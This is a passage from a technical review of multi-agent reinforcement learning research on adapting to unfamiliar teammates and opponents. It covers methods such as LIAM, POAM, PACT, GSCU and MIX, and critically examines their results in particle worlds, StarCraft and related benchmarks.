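*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) removed the need for such records. Its method, LIAM (local information agent modelling), has an encoder that reads only the controlled agent's own history, and decoders that need the other agents' data only during training. The paper tested LIAM on a version of the signalling task in which both agents move and send messages. Each agent must reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. Each agent also sees where its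 partner goes, so it can learn from the partner's response to its messages.

In each task, LIAM trained with ten fixed partner policies and was never told which one it faced. Its encoder produces a vector representing the partner. At the start of an episode, this vector is roughly an average over the possible partners, and it becomes more specific as the agent observes more. LIAM generally earned higher returns than a recurrent policy without an agent model. In some cases it came close to an ideal version whose encoder received the partner's actual observations and actions throughout the episode. Because the aim was a high average return with the ten training policies, these results show that an agent can recognise a familiar partner whose identity is hidden, which is easier than adapting to a new one.

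### Two controlled agents need more than two copies

LIAM controls one agent. Using the same policy for two agents on a team can fail, and Wang and colleagues show why with a one-bit game. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Uncontrolled agents choose 1 with probability 1/3.

Suppose first that the algorithm controls one agent, which chooses 1 with probability p. If it chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one of the other two agents chooses 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it chooses 1, the team wins when both of the others choose 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The team's chance of winning is therefore 4/9 for every p, so training with one controlled agent doesn't favor any particular value.

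Now put two copies of this agent beside one uncontrolled agent. The team wins if the copies choose differently and the third agent chooses 0, or if both copies choose 0 and the third agent chooses 1:

$$P(\text{win}) = 2p(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + (1-p)^2\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = (1-p)\big(\tfrac{1}{3} + p\big).$$

The maximum win rate is 4/9, at p = 1/3, but single-agent training could have ended at any value of p. Two copies that always choose 0 win 1/3 of the time, and two that always choose 1 never win. Agents that learn together can instead divide the roles. If one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win whenever the uncontrolled agent chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

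POAM therefore trains with different numbers of controlled agents. These agents share one network, which receives each agent's index so that they can take different roles. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of POAM with a single controlled agent and copied its policy to fill more places. In predator-prey, this version averaged a return of 9.1 in mixed teams with predators from five standard algorithms, whereas self-play teams from those algorithms averaged between 2.4 and 4.4 when mixed with one another. The copied policy had the advantage of training with teams from all five algorithms. It also did well on some StarCraft tasks, but full POAM was more consistent and reached a higher return in predator-prey.

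### New seeds of familiar algorithms

Wang and colleagues tested POAM on the three-predator task from their cross-play experiment, in which a catch requires two predators. They trained five teams to supply the predators that POAM doesn't control, one each with VDN, QMIX, IQL, IPPO and MAPPO. In each training episode, POAM controls either one or two predators, with equal probability, and predators from the five teams fill the remaining places.

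POAM is based on IPPO, but it also uses the uncontrolled predators' data to train its critic. All the predators share the reward, so the critic can also learn to predict returns from the uncontrolled predators' observations. On average, half of the three predators are uncontrolled, so this doubles the critic's data. The critic's estimates may be somewhat biased because the uncontrolled predators follow different policies, but including their data substantially improved returns, both for POAM and for a version without an agent model.

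The same data would cause more trouble for the actor. Its update compares an action's probability under the current policy with its probability when the policy took it. An uncontrolled predator's actions came from a different policy, so the comparison would be wrong. POAM's actor therefore learns only from the controlled agents' data.

To test POAM with unseen teammates, Wang and colleagues trained new teams with the same five algorithms but different random seeds. They compared POAM with IPPO trained in the same mixed teams, with the same extra data for the critic but no agent model. POAM earned significantly higher returns in predator-prey and in two of the four StarCraft tasks, with smaller gains in the other two. Its returns also varied less across teammates. However, the researchers trained each method only three times and treated each pairing of seeds as an independent result, so their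 standard errors are probably too small.

This is a mild test of how well POAM works with unfamiliar teammates. The new predators learned from the same reward, with the same algorithms and code, and chased the same prey. Changing the seed generally lowers returns, but the self-play teams' cross-play scores suggest that related algorithms produce similar hunting behaviour, and POAM had already trained with one team from every algorithm in the test. A harder test would be to train POAM with VDN, QMIX and IQL teams, then test it with IPPO and MAPPO teams.

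It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from adapting during an episode. Wang and colleagues checked the decoders' predictions over the course of one training run. Later in training, the predictions improved as each episode went on, as one would expect if the encoder were gathering information about its teammates. But predators might also become easier to predict once they have closed in on the prey. And even if the encoder does learn about its teammates, the gain may have come from the extra training signal making the policy better at hunting in general.

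### Credit for each agent's contribution

POAM gives every controlled agent the full team reward, even an agent that was far from the prey when it was caught. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this credit assignment problem with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's payoff by contribution. It is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the whole payoff, members who contribute equally receive equal shares, a member who contributes nothing receives nothing, and a member's share of two combined games is the sum of its shares in each.

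Calculating Shapley values directly would require the value of every possible subset of the team. Shapley Machine instead modifies POAM so that its training reflects these properties, apart from the one about members who contribute nothing. In place of the team reward R, agent i learns from

$$r_i = R - \alpha \sum_{j \neq i}\big(V_j(s_t) - \gamma V_j(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $V_j$ is the critic's value for agent j. The expression in brackets is the part of this step's reward that the critic attributes to agent j. If the team earns 1 point and the critic attributes 0.4 and 0.3 to the other two predators, agent i receives the remaining 0.3 when α is 1. Early in training the critic's values are unreliable, so the researchers use a smaller α to limit the damage. A further loss pushes the agents' values to add up to the team's return.

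The theory also suggests how many time steps ahead to look before relying on the critic's own estimates: the number of non-empty subsets of the team. For three predators this is 7, which worked best among the values tried in predator-prey. But the link between subsets and time steps is an assumption, supported mainly by the analogy that large subsets and long horizons both need more samples. For StarCraft teams of eight and ten, the formula gives 255 and 1,023 steps, and the researchers used the episode length instead.

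With five seeds per method, Shapley Machine outperformed POAM in predator-prey and two StarCraft tasks, and matched it in the two StarCraft tasks with the largest teams. These results come from learning curves in the environments used to test POAM, where Wang and colleagues measured their own curves with the training teammates. Better credit assignment seems to help agents learn to work in mixed teams, but it gives them no new way to recognise an unfamiliar teammate.

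### Teammates with different aims

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PACT*, made the teammates more varied by changing what they were trained to do. They trained groups of predators on a weighted sum of both sides' rewards,

$$R = w\,(r_1 + r_2 + r_3) + v\,q,$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the predators' own rewards and q is the prey's. They used four pairs of weights (w, v), from (1.0, 1.0) for strong pursuit to (0.5, 1.2) for the most cautious behaviour. Under the standard rewards, where a touch earns each predator 10 points and costs the prey 10, a touch would be worth 20 points to the strong-pursuit group and 3 to the most cautious one. The prey's penalty for nearing the edge of the field would then matter eight times as much to the cautious group, relative to a catch.

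Every test team combines controlled agents with agents from two such groups that have never interacted with each other. Doing well requires more than recognising one type of teammate. Suppose teammates can be of type A, B or C, and the right action is 1 unless an A and a C are together, when it is 0. A policy trained only with pairs of the same type can always choose 1 and never fail during training. If it is then tested with the three mixed pairs in equal numbers, it succeeds only 2/3 of the time, while a policy that recognises both types can succeed every time.

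PACT starts with an encoder and decoders like POAM's but produces a separate vector for each agent. During training, it also receives labels for the reward each uncontrolled teammate learned from. A contrastive loss uses these labels to pull together the vectors of teammates with the same reward type and push apart those of different types, much like Grover and colleagues' identification objective. A graph network then passes information between the agents' vectors to summarize the whole team.

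The held-out teammates came from reward settings not used in training, a larger shift than a new seed. The table shows mean predator-prey returns over five seeds, with 95% intervals. "MPG" marks methods trained in the same mixed teams as PACT.

| Method | Training teammates | Agent model | Mean return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, the best self-play method | Its own team | None | 2.12 | 1.75 to 2.49 |
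| IPPO-MPG | Mixed groups | None | 6.50 | 3.87 to 9.13 |
| POAM-MPG | Mixed groups | POAM's | 10.10 | 6.89 to 13.31 |
| PACT | Mixed groups | PACT's | 12.80 | 8.95 to 16.65 |

The intervals of the three methods trained in mixed teams all overlap, but that alone does not rule out real differences. If the seeds are independent, PACT leads POAM by 2.7 points (± about 5.0), POAM leads IPPO by 3.6 (± about 4.2), and PACT leads IPPO by 6.3 (± about 4.7). Either of the first two leads could be due to chance, while the third is more convincing. The results therefore support some benefit from PACT's full agent model, but five seeds are too few to establish what the contrastive loss and graph network add to POAM's simpler design.

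The largest gain in the table comes from training in mixed teams. IPPO, which trained this way without an agent model, scored three times as much as the best self-play method. The self-play methods faced a somewhat different test, in which teammates came only from other algorithms, but the gap is large enough that practice with varied partners probably mattered at least as much as the agent model.

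The predator-prey test also uses very small groups. Its two uncontrolled predators come from different groups, so each group has one member, and only one predator is left to control. The test therefore shows how one learner copes with two teammates who are unfamiliar to it and to each other, but not whether several controlled agents coordinate well around them.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how differently the groups behave, using statistics such as their speed, distance from the prey and spread. Cooperation generally became harder as this difference grew, especially for IPPO and POAM. POAM may have struggled because its vectors did not clearly separate the types of teammate. In plots for IQL teammates trained with two different rewards, POAM's vectors overlapped heavily, while PACT's formed clearer clusters. However, this comparison is biased towards PACT, because its plotted vectors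 come from an extra layer trained to separate the types, and the policy does not receive that layer's output.

### More time to adapt

POAM trains with new teammates in every episode and has 100 steps to learn about them. In-context reinforcement learning gives an agent much longer, because a sequence model, usually a transformer, chooses actions from a history that can span many episodes, without changing its weights. If the model can infer a partner's habits from this history, its returns should rise from one episode to the next.

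Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested this in OvercookedV2, a two-player cooking game in which each player sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. Like particle-world tasks, the game poses the problem of inferring a partner's policy from partial observations. They recorded ordinary reinforcement learners training with 80 different partners in each kitchen and kept about 150 million steps of the best records. One method, Algorithm Distillation, learns to continue these records of improvement. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict what an expert would do, given examples of play with the same partner.

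Reinforcement learning produced all the training partners, but the main test paired the learners with four families of hand-written cooks. Each learner played 100 episodes with each cook. The table shows average returns across all the cooks and six familiar kitchens.

| Learner | Average return |
|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 |
| AMAGO, trained offline to maximise return | 8.3 |
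| Random actions | 7.4 |

The averages are close partly because one family of cooks needs little help. In four of the six kitchens, it earned between 35 and 40 points even with a random partner. Improvement over the 100 episodes would be better evidence of adaptation, but returns hardly improved. In one kitchen, the first two methods scored −18.0 and −23.4 when paired with the least capable cooks, well below the 0 scored by random play.

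Jing and colleagues also tested new partners trained by reinforcement learning, a milder change that is closer to POAM's test. Scores in familiar kitchens were moderately better, but the learners adapted only weakly. Showing the model its partner's actions raised Algorithm Distillation's average with the hand-written cooks only from 8.1 to 9.0. Larger models and an extra loss for predicting the next observation didn't produce strong adaptation either.

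One possible cause is that the default history was too short to show much learning. It covered 500 steps, or five recorded episodes, while each training record contained about 146 episodes. A model that continues such a record at the original learner's pace would improve very little in five episodes. But extending the history to as many as 10,000 steps, or about 100 episodes, brought only modest gains in some settings. The slow pace also cannot explain the failure of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns the expert's actions directly.

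These results weaken the idea that a long history and a large model are enough for adaptation to emerge. They are less direct evidence against POAM or PACT, which learn by playing in mixed teams and use decoders that predict teammates' actions, because none of the benchmark's variants included both mixed-team training and such a decoder.

### Late, wrong or unused vectors

Even a perfect encoder needs time to identify how a teammate behaves. Suppose a teammate is equally likely to prefer left or right, and at each step it pushes towards its preferred side 60% of the time. Each push to the left multiplies the odds that it prefers left by 1.5, and each push to the right divides them by 1.5. To be 95% sure, an observer needs to see eight more pushes to one side than to the other, which takes about 40 steps on average, while a standard particle-world episode lasts 25. If the teammate pushes towards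 its preferred side 90% of the time, a lead of two pushes is enough, which takes about 2.5 steps on average. An agent model can therefore help early in an episode if teammates behave very differently from one another, but subtle differences may become clear only after the agents have committed to a plan.

When the evidence about a teammate is unclear, the training loss can also produce a misleading summary. If the teammate is equally likely to end up at −1 or 1, predicting 0 gives the smallest average squared error, even though the teammate will never be there. The action decoder avoids this problem because it predicts a probability for each action and can represent an even split.

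More time with an unfamiliar teammate may not help. The encoder is trained to distinguish the behaviours in its training data, and its loss does not train it to flag a teammate that resembles none of them. A new predator that approaches like a QMIX agent but times its attack like an IPPO agent could receive a vector close to that of a training team with quite different needs. The policy would then respond as if the predator belonged to that team. Grover and colleagues' vectors separated new listeners much less clearly than familiar ones. *Dreaming Of Others* proposes keeping separate vectors for the environment and the teammate, but does not test whether this helps.

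A policy can also fail to use an accurate vector. In LIAM, the reward does not affect the encoder, so the vector contains whatever helps to predict the partner, whether or not it matters for choosing an action. The policy learns to use this information only if different training partners call for different responses. If nine out of ten partners go left, a policy that always goes right already does well, so it gains little from learning to use a vector that correctly identifies the tenth.

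Replacing the vector during a test can show whether a policy uses it. Grover and colleagues did this in a wrestling game between simulated robots, giving their agents either a vector of zeros or the vector of a different opponent. Performance fell in both cases, but it fell more with zeros. A vector of zeros is unlike any input the policy received in training, so the drop with a different opponent's vector is better evidence that the policy was using information about its opponent. Giving POAM or PACT predators the vector from a different teammate would help separate adaptation from generally better hunting. If their returns with new teammates stayed the same, the agent model's benefit would have come from training rather than from inference during play.

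## Does modelling opponents help against new ones?

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies believes that its opponent shows heads 70% of the time. If the belief is right, always showing heads earns an average of 0.4 per round, while flipping the coin earns 0. If the opponent was setting a trap and now always shows tails, the matcher loses 1 per round. Always showing heads is therefore better than flipping the coin only if the matcher is more than 71% sure of its belief. Opponents, unlike teammates, often gain by encouraging a wrong guess.

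*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, describes the choice in zero-sum games between an equilibrium policy and a best response to an estimated opponent. The equilibrium policy is too cautious against a weak opponent because it does not exploit mistakes. The best response exploits them, but it has no guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that a poker player's estimate of an opponent can be wrong because the player started from wrong assumptions about how opponents behave, or has seen too few hands to separate habit from luck. An opponent who has looked timid, on purpose or because of bad cards, may also turn aggressive once he realises how others see him. A particle-world agent has little evidence about its opponents either, because episodes are so short.

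Exact equilibrium policies are rarely available in particle worlds, so playing safely usually means using one fixed policy trained against many opponents or for the worst case. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, argue that worst-case training is too pessimistic when the agents' interests partly agree. Their method trains several MADDPG policies per agent for each scenario in a known list, and a predictor then chooses among them based on what the agent has observed so far. The method outperformed both MADDPG and the worst-case method M3DDPG in three benchmark environments. But it can only choose among stored policies, and it has no separate cautious policy for when the evidence is poor.

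### Switching between exploiting and playing safely

*Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) presents GSCU, a method that includes a cautious policy. Before play, GSCU learns vectors that represent opponents' policies and trains a single best response that takes such a vector as input. During play, it keeps a probability distribution over the vectors that might describe the current opponent. Because it doesn't have to assign the opponent to a known type, it can describe a new opponent with a vector between those of familiar ones.

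The best response to this estimate is the greedy policy, and the alternative is a fixed conservative policy. GSCU chooses between them with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which learns from the rewards of repeated choices and does not assume that those rewards stay the same over time. A standard algorithm of this kind gives each option a weight and picks options with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each trial, it multiplies the chosen option's weight by

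$$\exp(\eta\, r / p),$$

where r is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, p is the probability with which the algorithm chose the option, and η sets the speed of learning. With two equal weights and η = 0.1, one trial with the full reward raises the chosen option's probability from 50% to 55%.

In *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (GSCU), Fu and colleagues show that switching between a greedy and a conservative policy has lower regret in theory than always using either one. They also report that GSCU outperformed earlier methods. The released code covers MPE's predator-prey and Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Its poker tests include seen, unseen, mixed and adaptive opponents.

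GSCU is designed for repeated encounters. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that GSCU's belief about the opponent depends on past episodes. The bandit algorithm also needs repeated trials, so it offers little protection in a first encounter. Switching between policies can't help if both do badly against the new opponent.

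### Placing a new opponent among known ones

A vector for a new opponent is more useful if similar opponents have similar vectors. Grover and colleagues' identification objective does not ensure this, because it pushes the vectors of any two different agents apart, even if they behave almost identically. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, instead train an encoder φ to make the distance between two vectors match the difference between the opponents' policies:

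$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert \phi(h^i) - \phi(h^j)\rVert - d(\pi^i, \pi^j)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $h^i$ is the learner's history of observations against opponent i. To calculate d when actions are discrete, the researchers hold the learner's policy fixed and count how often each combination of its action and the opponent's occurs. They then add the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two opponents' frequencies in both directions. For continuous actions, they use a different measure of distance between samples.

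Three defenders might chase an attacker in 20%, 50% and 80% of steps and guard a target in the rest. If only their actions are counted, the middle defender is 0.42 from each of the others, which are 1.66 apart. No set of points can have exactly these distances, because 0.42 + 0.42 is less than 1.66. The best fit puts the three defenders' vectors on a line, with the middle one 0.69 from each end. A new defender that chases half the time should land near the middle vector, where the policy has already learned a suitable response.

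Jiang and colleagues tested the method in a modified version of keep-away. An attacker tries to touch a target while a hand-written defender tries to stop it. The defender returns to the target when the attacker is further from it than a threshold, and otherwise moves towards the attacker. The researchers trained the attacker against defenders with thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0, then tested it against one with a threshold of 0.5.

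Over five seeds, the attacker earned more reward against the new defender than three alternatives did: one with no encoder, one with an encoder trained to predict the defender's actions, and one with an encoder trained only to tell defenders apart. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the defenders' positions, including the new one's, reflected their thresholds.

This is a mild test, since the new threshold lies between two familiar ones and the defender's rule is otherwise the same. A second task, in which the learner and an opponent pull on a ball, tested a larger change. Training opponents pulled with a force of at most 1.0, while test opponents pulled in random directions with forces of up to 1.7. The distance-based method again did best. The method that predicts actions did about as well early in training, but its test reward later declined.

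The distance measure counts actions without recording the situations in which they occurred, so two opponents that push in each direction equally often, but at different moments, could look the same.

### Four predictions at once

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent's next action is not always the best thing to predict. MIX, a method from Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, makes four kinds of prediction and learns how much to use each. Its four recurrent encoders take in the learner's observations and previous actions. They learn to predict the opponents' actions, the opponents' current observations, the future state, and the learner's future rewards. As in LIAM, the decoders that make these predictions are needed only during training.

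A learned gate combines the four encoders' outputs into a single vector for the policy:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k \odot e^k, \qquad [w^1,\dots,w^4] = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(e^1,\dots,e^4)\big),$$

where $e^k$ is the output of encoder k after conversion to a common length, g is the gate's network and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. For every entry, the four weights sum to 1. Each encoder learns only from its own prediction errors, but the gate learns from the policy's rewards. An accurate prediction that doesn't help the policy can therefore receive a low weight, which a method with one fixed kind of prediction can't do.

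The reward encoder learns to pick the sum of the learner's next few rewards (five in predator-prey) out of a batch that also contains sums from other moments. In predator-prey, this worked noticeably better than training it to predict the sum directly by minimising the squared error.

In the predator-prey task, the learner controls the prey, which gains 1 point when exactly one predator touches it and loses 1 when several do. The predators gain only when at least two of them touch the prey at once. The prey sees predators and obstacles only within 0.5 units, so it has to approach one predator while guessing where the others are. An episode lasts 100 steps.

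Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained the predators with MAPPO and split them into three pairs of separate training and test sets. The pairs differed in whether predators received no bonus, a small bonus or a larger bonus for acting differently from previously trained predators. The researchers trained each method ten times for the tests against unseen predators and five times for those against familiar ones. Because MAPPO produced all the predators, the tests resemble a change of seed more than a change of algorithm.

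The researchers compared MIX with three other opponent models (LIAM, MeLIBA and OMG) and with PPO without an opponent model. MeLIBA predicts opponents' actions, and OMG predicts a future state. Every method generally performed worse against unseen opponents. In predator-prey, MIX still matched or beat the others at all three levels of opponent diversity. Its advantage was clearest against the most diverse opponents, though results were noisier against unseen opponents than against familiar ones.

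OMG did worse than PPO without an opponent model in one case, against familiar predators trained without the diversity bonus. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute its poor results in this task to limited vision, which makes the full future state hard to predict. In a grid foraging game where agents see everything, OMG matched MIX against familiar opponents with little or no added diversity, and slightly outperformed it against new opponents trained without the bonus. Predicting future states can therefore help when agents see the full present state, but poor predictions can lead to worse results than using no opponent model.

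Among policies that used only one of the four encoders, those that predicted rewards did best in predator-prey and foraging but poorly in Kuhn poker. In poker, predicting the opponent's observations or the future state worked best, probably because the opponent's observation includes its hidden card. Predicting only actions generally worked poorly in all three games. MIX matched the best single encoder in predator-prey, beat it in foraging and did slightly worse than it in poker.

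The poker test also shows that a new opponent does not always require a new response. The researchers divided the opponent's possible strategies into six regions, so that one counter-strategy wins throughout each region, and drew one unseen opponent from each. The six training opponents appear to cover the same regions. If they do, the learner had already practised every response it needed.

### New predators, a new style and a new algorithm

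*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, November 2026) used the same basic task, in which the prey should touch exactly one predator, but with a wider range of held-out predators. Episodes lasted 50 steps. The researchers trained predators with IPPO in three styles: direct pursuit, interception and flanking. The held-out predators included new instances of these styles, an unseen style in which predators spread out, and predators trained with MAPPO.

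SLICR derives the prey's reward from a formula in strategy logic, a formal language for statements about what agents' strategies can achieve. One version of the formula requires the prey to have a successful strategy for each strategy the predators might use. This lets the prey adapt to its opponents, so it receives a vector describing them from an encoder that resembles LIAM's but also learns to predict the predators' next five actions. The other version requires a single strategy that succeeds against all predators, so the prey receives no opponent vector. The first version roughly corresponds to exploiting a guess about the opponents, and the second to playing safely.

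The table gives the median number of times the prey touched exactly one predator, over 100 test episodes.

| Version of SLICR | Seen predators | Unseen predators | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an opponent vector | 2,765 | 2,749 | −0.6% |
| Without an opponent vector | 2,239 | 2,369 | +5.8% |

The version with an opponent vector scored 526 more touches against seen predators and 380 more against unseen ones. Its advantage was 28% smaller against unseen predators but still large. The vector may not explain all of this advantage, because this version also had more than twice as many parameters (250,000 compared with 111,000).

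The small loss against unseen predators is hard to interpret because the version without a vector did better against them than against familiar ones. The unseen predators may have been easier for the prey. Best-response scores against each group would show whether this is true.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues also give one combined score for all the held-out predators, so readers cannot compare the losses from a new instance, a new style and a new algorithm. IPPO produced 21 of the 33 held-out predators. Good results against new instances of familiar styles could therefore hide a large loss against the spreading style or the MAPPO predators.

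It is also unclear what "unseen" means in the table. The researchers used an older set of opponents as well, in which the unseen teams were new combinations of predators from training, and they do not specify which set produced the scores. If it was the older one, the small loss applies to new team compositions rather than new policies.

SLICR also outperformed LIAM. With the newer set of predators, its lead late in training reached about 200 touches against seen predators and 500 against unseen ones. But LIAM learned from the environment's usual reward, while SLICR learned from its formula, so the lead does not measure the value of a better opponent model.

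### When an opponent's goal is worth predicting

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), released in October 2026, looks more directly at when opponent modelling helps. Two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid and see only nearby cells. A transformer models the opponent by producing a heatmap of where the opponent is probably heading. After each training episode, the algorithm labels the earlier steps with the food that the opponent eventually reached, so the model never needs access to the opponent's plans.

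The learner trained against a greedy forager, which heads for the nearest food it believes is available. Petran and Edelkamp then tested the learner against two opponents its policy had not trained against. One, a random forager, picks food at random and keeps pursuing it until it is gone. The other, a tracker that can see everything, goes to the food nearest the learner to block the learner. The opponent model's initial training, however, included games with the random forager.

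The researchers also replaced the heatmap with zeros in the test, to separate the benefits of prediction during play from its benefits during training. The table shows how many more pieces of food the learner collected than an otherwise similar learner without an opponent model. It covers the map with widely spaced food, where an equal share is 3.5 pieces. The learning targets included three steps of actual reward in stable training and only one in unstable training, where the learner without an opponent model often learned badly.

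| Opponent | Visibility | Stable training | Stable, heatmap removed | Unstable training | Unstable, heatmap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager (seen) | Low | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy forager (seen) | High | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Random forager (unseen) | Low | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Random forager (unseen) | High | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
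| Tracker (unseen) | Low | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker (unseen) | High | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

After stable training, the opponent model helped against both foragers but hardly at all against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp attribute this difference to the opponents' targets. A forager's target is a piece of food, and its movements reveal which one, whereas a tracker's target depends on the learner's own position, which is already available to the learner.

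The amount of food also mattered. On a second map, where food was densely packed, both learners collected close to an equal share or slightly more whenever training worked well. A learner that loses one piece there has another nearby, so knowing where the opponent is heading is less useful.

These results come from only three seeds per setting, and the comparisons with unstable training and low visibility exclude one run in which the learner without an opponent model collapsed. With stable training and low visibility, the advantage of modelling opponents against the random forager had a standard deviation as large as its mean. The pattern across settings is therefore stronger evidence than any single result.

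If the same reasoning applies to particle worlds, the value of predicting an opponent's destination should depend on the task. In physical deception, predicting where the cooperating agents are heading could help the adversary find the target. In predator-prey, the predators are heading for the prey, so the prey gains more from predicting when they will arrive and whether a second predator is close behind. This may be why predicting future rewards worked so well in the predator-prey task used to test MIX.

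### Recognising opponents or learning better

The experiments with POAM did not show whether an agent model helps by identifying other agents during play or only by providing an extra training signal. Petran and Edelkamp found evidence of both effects. After stable training, removing the heatmap eliminated the advantage in five of six settings, so the policy relied on it during play. After unstable training, some of the advantage remained in every setting, and all of it remained in one. In those cases, the opponent model had helped the agent learn a better policy that no longer fully depended on the predictions.

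Replacing the heatmap with zeros probably exaggerates the importance of prediction during play, because the policy is unfamiliar with that input, as it was with the vectors of zeros in Grover and colleagues' wrestling test. The heatmap also summarises past observations that the other learner did not have, so some of its value could come from a record of where the opponent was rather than a prediction of where it would go.

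Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested the same question by giving simpler networks the same four prediction tasks as MIX. One network had no memory and made the predictions as a side task. Another used one recurrent encoder for all four tasks, with as many parameters as MIX's four encoders together. In predator-prey with limited vision, both did better than PPO without an opponent model. The network without memory could not combine information about an opponent over several steps, so its improvement probably came from the extra training signal.

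When the researchers let the prey see all the predators, MIX still improved on PPO, but neither simpler network did. Extra prediction tasks alone therefore don't explain MIX's advantage. The researchers suggest that training the four encoders separately helps because the tasks don't interfere with one another. That would explain how MIX learns better representations, but it doesn't show whether the policy uses them to recognise opponents.

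The vectors contain information about who the opponent is. A linear probe on MIX's combined vector, or on its reward encoder alone, identified the opponent far more often than chance and more often than a probe on an untrained encoder with the same design as the reward encoder. However, the probes chose only among opponents from training, and the comparisons with simpler networks in predator-prey also used familiar opponents, so neither result shows how well MIX recognises the behaviour of an opponent that was not in its training.

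The best-supported benefit of opponent modelling against new opponents comes from recognising behaviour similar to something in training. Jiang and colleagues' attacker handled a defender whose threshold lay between familiar ones, and Petran and Edelkamp's learner handled a forager that the opponent model had already encountered. When the prey can see only part of the field, predicting future rewards looks most promising, while predicting the whole future state is risky. An extra training signal can help even if the agent fails to recognise its opponent, but it gives no protection against an opponent that exploits a wrong guess. Among these methods, only GSCU can explicitly switch to a cautious policy when acting on its guesses no longer brings good rewards, and it needs repeated encounters to do this.

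## Do the findings hold in larger games and on robots?

Particle worlds leave out much of what makes teamwork difficult elsewhere. A standard episode lasts only 25 steps, agents receive exact positions instead of camera images, and teammates often have the same abilities and the same job. This simplicity lets researchers repeat training runs with little compute and choose every partner's policy, so they can isolate the effect of a new partner. Larger games and robots usually allow fewer runs and less control.

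It is hard to predict how the missing features would affect performance with strangers. A longer episode gives an agent more time to work out what a new teammate is doing, but also more chances to get in the teammate's way. Having distinct roles could make a stranger easier to predict, but it could also leave the team without a skill it needs.

### Mixed teams in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues ran their M-N cross-play test on both predator-prey and StarCraft II battles, with the same five algorithms. In StarCraft II, each unit sees only within a certain radius, and the game controls the enemies. The table shows average returns for teams in self-play and for teams that mix two algorithms. The last column is for teams in which copies of the single-agent POAM policy play beside agents trained with the five algorithms. The row for three Stalkers against five Zealots leaves out QMIX.

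| Task | Self-play | Mixed algorithms | Loss | Copied POAM policy in mixed teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 3 predators | 13.4 | 3.7 | 73% | 9.1 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 14.5 | 11.0 | 24% | 19.1 |
| 8 marines ("8m") | 19.5 | 15.7 | 19% | 14.3 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 10% | 15.9 |

The label "8m" could refer to eight marines against nine, which was one of the main experiments, or eight against eight, which the researchers tried but dropped because mixing seeds had little effect. It probably means eight against nine, since the paper presents the 8m results alongside those for its other main tasks.

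Mixed teams lost a much smaller share of their return in StarCraft than in predator-prey, but the percentages are not directly comparable. A StarCraft team earns reward for all the damage it does, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, and the researchers scale the total so that the maximum is 20. A losing team can therefore still earn much of that maximum. If a win on 8m were worth 20 and an average defeat 8, the teams' returns would imply that self-play teams won 96% of their battles and mixed teams 64%. A 19% lower return would then mean a third fewer wins.

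Predator-prey also requires much tighter timing than StarCraft, because predators that reach the prey one after the other don't score a catch. Marines do better when they concentrate their fire, but shots fired at slightly different moments still do damage. The smaller loss in StarCraft is therefore weak evidence that its policies are more adaptable.

In the Stalker task, the copied POAM policy did far better than ordinary mixed teams, as it had in predator-prey, but it did worse in both marine tasks. One likely reason is that copies of an agent trained alone don't coordinate well in large numbers. Teams made entirely of copies scored 20.2 with three Stalkers, but only 12.4 with eight marines and 12.2 with ten. This weakness might not show up in a three-agent particle world.

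The number of strangers on a team also affects performance. With five marines against six, QMIX's returns fell most when about three of the five were strangers, while IPPO's were lowest with two. Adding another stranger does not always make performance worse, because a large group from the same training run can coordinate among themselves.

### Drones and observers

The marines on a team all have the same abilities, and Wang and colleagues caution that POAM's shared network may not suit teams whose agents need very different roles. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, studied a team with distinct roles in a simulation called HeMAC. Two drones chase moving targets, while two observers make targets visible to nearby drones. The drones use up their batteries as they move and recharge by capturing targets. The two roles have different observations, actions and rewards.

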